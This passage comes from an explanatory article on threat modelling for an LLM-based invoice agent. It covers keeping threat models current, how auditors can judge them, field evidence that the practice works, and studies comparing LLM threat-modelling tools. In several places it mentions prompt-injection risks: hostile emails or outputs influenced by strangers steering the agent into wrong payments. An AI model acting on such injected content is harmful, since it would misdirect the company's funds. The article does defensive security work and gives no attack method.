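| New user of the agent's output | Who relies on text that a stranger may have influenced | The paths that begin at the output |
| Incident or near miss | Confidence in an assumption | Every path that depends on the same assumption |

The row for new users is based on the agencies' fictional example of a procurement agent, whose outputs other agents gradually came to rely on. For incidents, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding causes in how the whole system works. If a false summary fools a clerk, the investigation should therefore also cover why one clerk's mistake was enough to cause a loss.

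Parts of a threat model made at design time go stale. Attack techniques and success rates can change within months, and the list of tools can change with any release. Other parts last much longer. As long as the company accepts invoices by email, strangers can write to it, and a thief will profit from a changed bank account. The most important requirements depend on these lasting facts, so a new wording for an injection doesn't affect them.

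The company can use software to detect when the threat model is out of date. Before each release, the software compares the system's tools, data stores and permissions with those on the threat model's map of the system, and blocks the release if any aren't listed. Whoever adds a tool then has to update the map. This check misses changes outside the company, such as a supplier that starts letting subcontractors write its product sheets, so the team also needs to review the threat model every year.

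The objection is stronger for a general assistant whose users connect new services every week, because a map of individual tools can't keep up. The company would need rules for whole classes of tools, for example that an assistant loses access to private files once a user connects any tool that can send data out.

### Judging someone else's threat model

An auditor or manager who has to judge the work can check four things:

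| Check | Evidence from the invoice agent | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Every source has a label | A table of who can write to emails, contracts, tool descriptions and logs | One label, "internal", for everything the company stores |
| Every path has an answer, or a named person has accepted the risk | The head of accounts accepts that a hostile email can cause a wrong payment to a real supplier, up to the value of the order | A committee as owner, or no accepted risks |
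| The threat model changed at least one component | The company bought payment software that accepts only a supplier number | Every control is a setting in a product the company already had |
| A record of rejected options exists | The first sketch with five tools, and the reasons for dropping it | Only the final design |

The judge should also read a few entries closely. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti consider a threat description useful if it points to the design flaw, proposes a mitigation, gives reasons the threat matters, and fits the particular system (*On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*). An entry such as "Prompt injection could compromise the agent" does none of these things.

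Someone who writes a threat model after the design is finished tends to work backwards from the controls, which makes the result suspiciously neat. Every threat has a matching control, and threats that the chosen products don't address are missing. The requirements use vendors' language, such as "incoming mail must pass through an AI classifier". The first diagram already includes product names, and the design passed every test on the first attempt.

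The judge can ask for earlier drafts and compare their dates with the contracts. People can backdate a draft, but a request sent to vendors is harder to fake. If the company asked vendors for software that accepts only supplier numbers, somebody had thought about the threat before the company bought anything.

These signs can mislead. A team that began with a cautious design may have had little to change, and a company that buys a finished product can only model its threats afterwards. A late threat model is still useful if its writers give its true date and list the risks they can no longer remove by changing the design.

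### Evidence that threat modelling works

The best field evidence comes from an organisation defending existing systems. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues describe introducing threat modelling to 25 employees of New York City Cyber Command in 2017. After an hour's training, the employees took an average of 37 minutes each to identify the asset their work most depended on and plan how to protect it. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were using the method regularly.

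The employees proposed 147 measures and considered about a third of them new to the organisation. Over 120 days, the measures that the city adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented five hijackings of privileged accounts and uncovered three vulnerable web servers. The city previously had no defences where it placed these measures, so Stevens and colleagues could credit the results to them. But the participants were volunteers, and the study had no comparison group, so two hours of any structured attention to security might have found the same gaps.

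*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) summarises a case study of STRIDE at a company with five agile projects, which identified 21 challenges. The researchers concluded that teams need to understand properly how to identify threats before STRIDE is useful to them.

None of this evidence measures whether finding a threat before design costs less than finding it later, so that claim still depends on practitioners' judgement. For AI systems the evidence is more indirect. Tests of architectures show that a design choice can prevent most attacks that would otherwise succeed, but they don't show that teams who model threats early are more likely to make that choice. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* offers the closest evidence, an early-stage comparison of defences by cost, but its scores are estimates.

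### Tools that automate the work

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested two tools on applications built with deliberate flaws. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's long-established Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications, but not the list of flaws. An expert then decided which flaws were covered by the threats each tool reported.

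| | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA, best set-up | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud application | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, a banking application | 63 | 58 | 35 |
| Of these, flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The bottom row is a good reason not to rely on an older tool for an AI system. But the comparison favours the new tool in other ways. Adamov and colleagues counted the flaws each tool found but not its false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored perfectly. ThreMoLIA's 58 combines the results of two set-ups, which found 54 and 52 on their own. Both applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

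*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with those of novices and experts, for two systems that use biometric login. The tools performed poorly overall and were worst at identifying the threats that experts found. The way the researchers prompted the tools mattered about as much as the reasoning ability of the underlying model.

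*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports tests of three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models were fast and suggested some plausible threats that weren't on the list, but their work lacked an expert's depth and reliability. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had eight models sort threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement wasn't consistent or large enough to make them reliable.

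Newer models are on sale and may do better. For now, the invoice team should make its own map first, then run a tool two or three times to look for paths it missed, with a person checking each suggestion. The tool shouldn't decide which risks to accept. Because a tool can produce a complete-looking threat model for a finished system in minutes, a judge should give little weight to a long list of plausible threats unless the team can show what it rejected.
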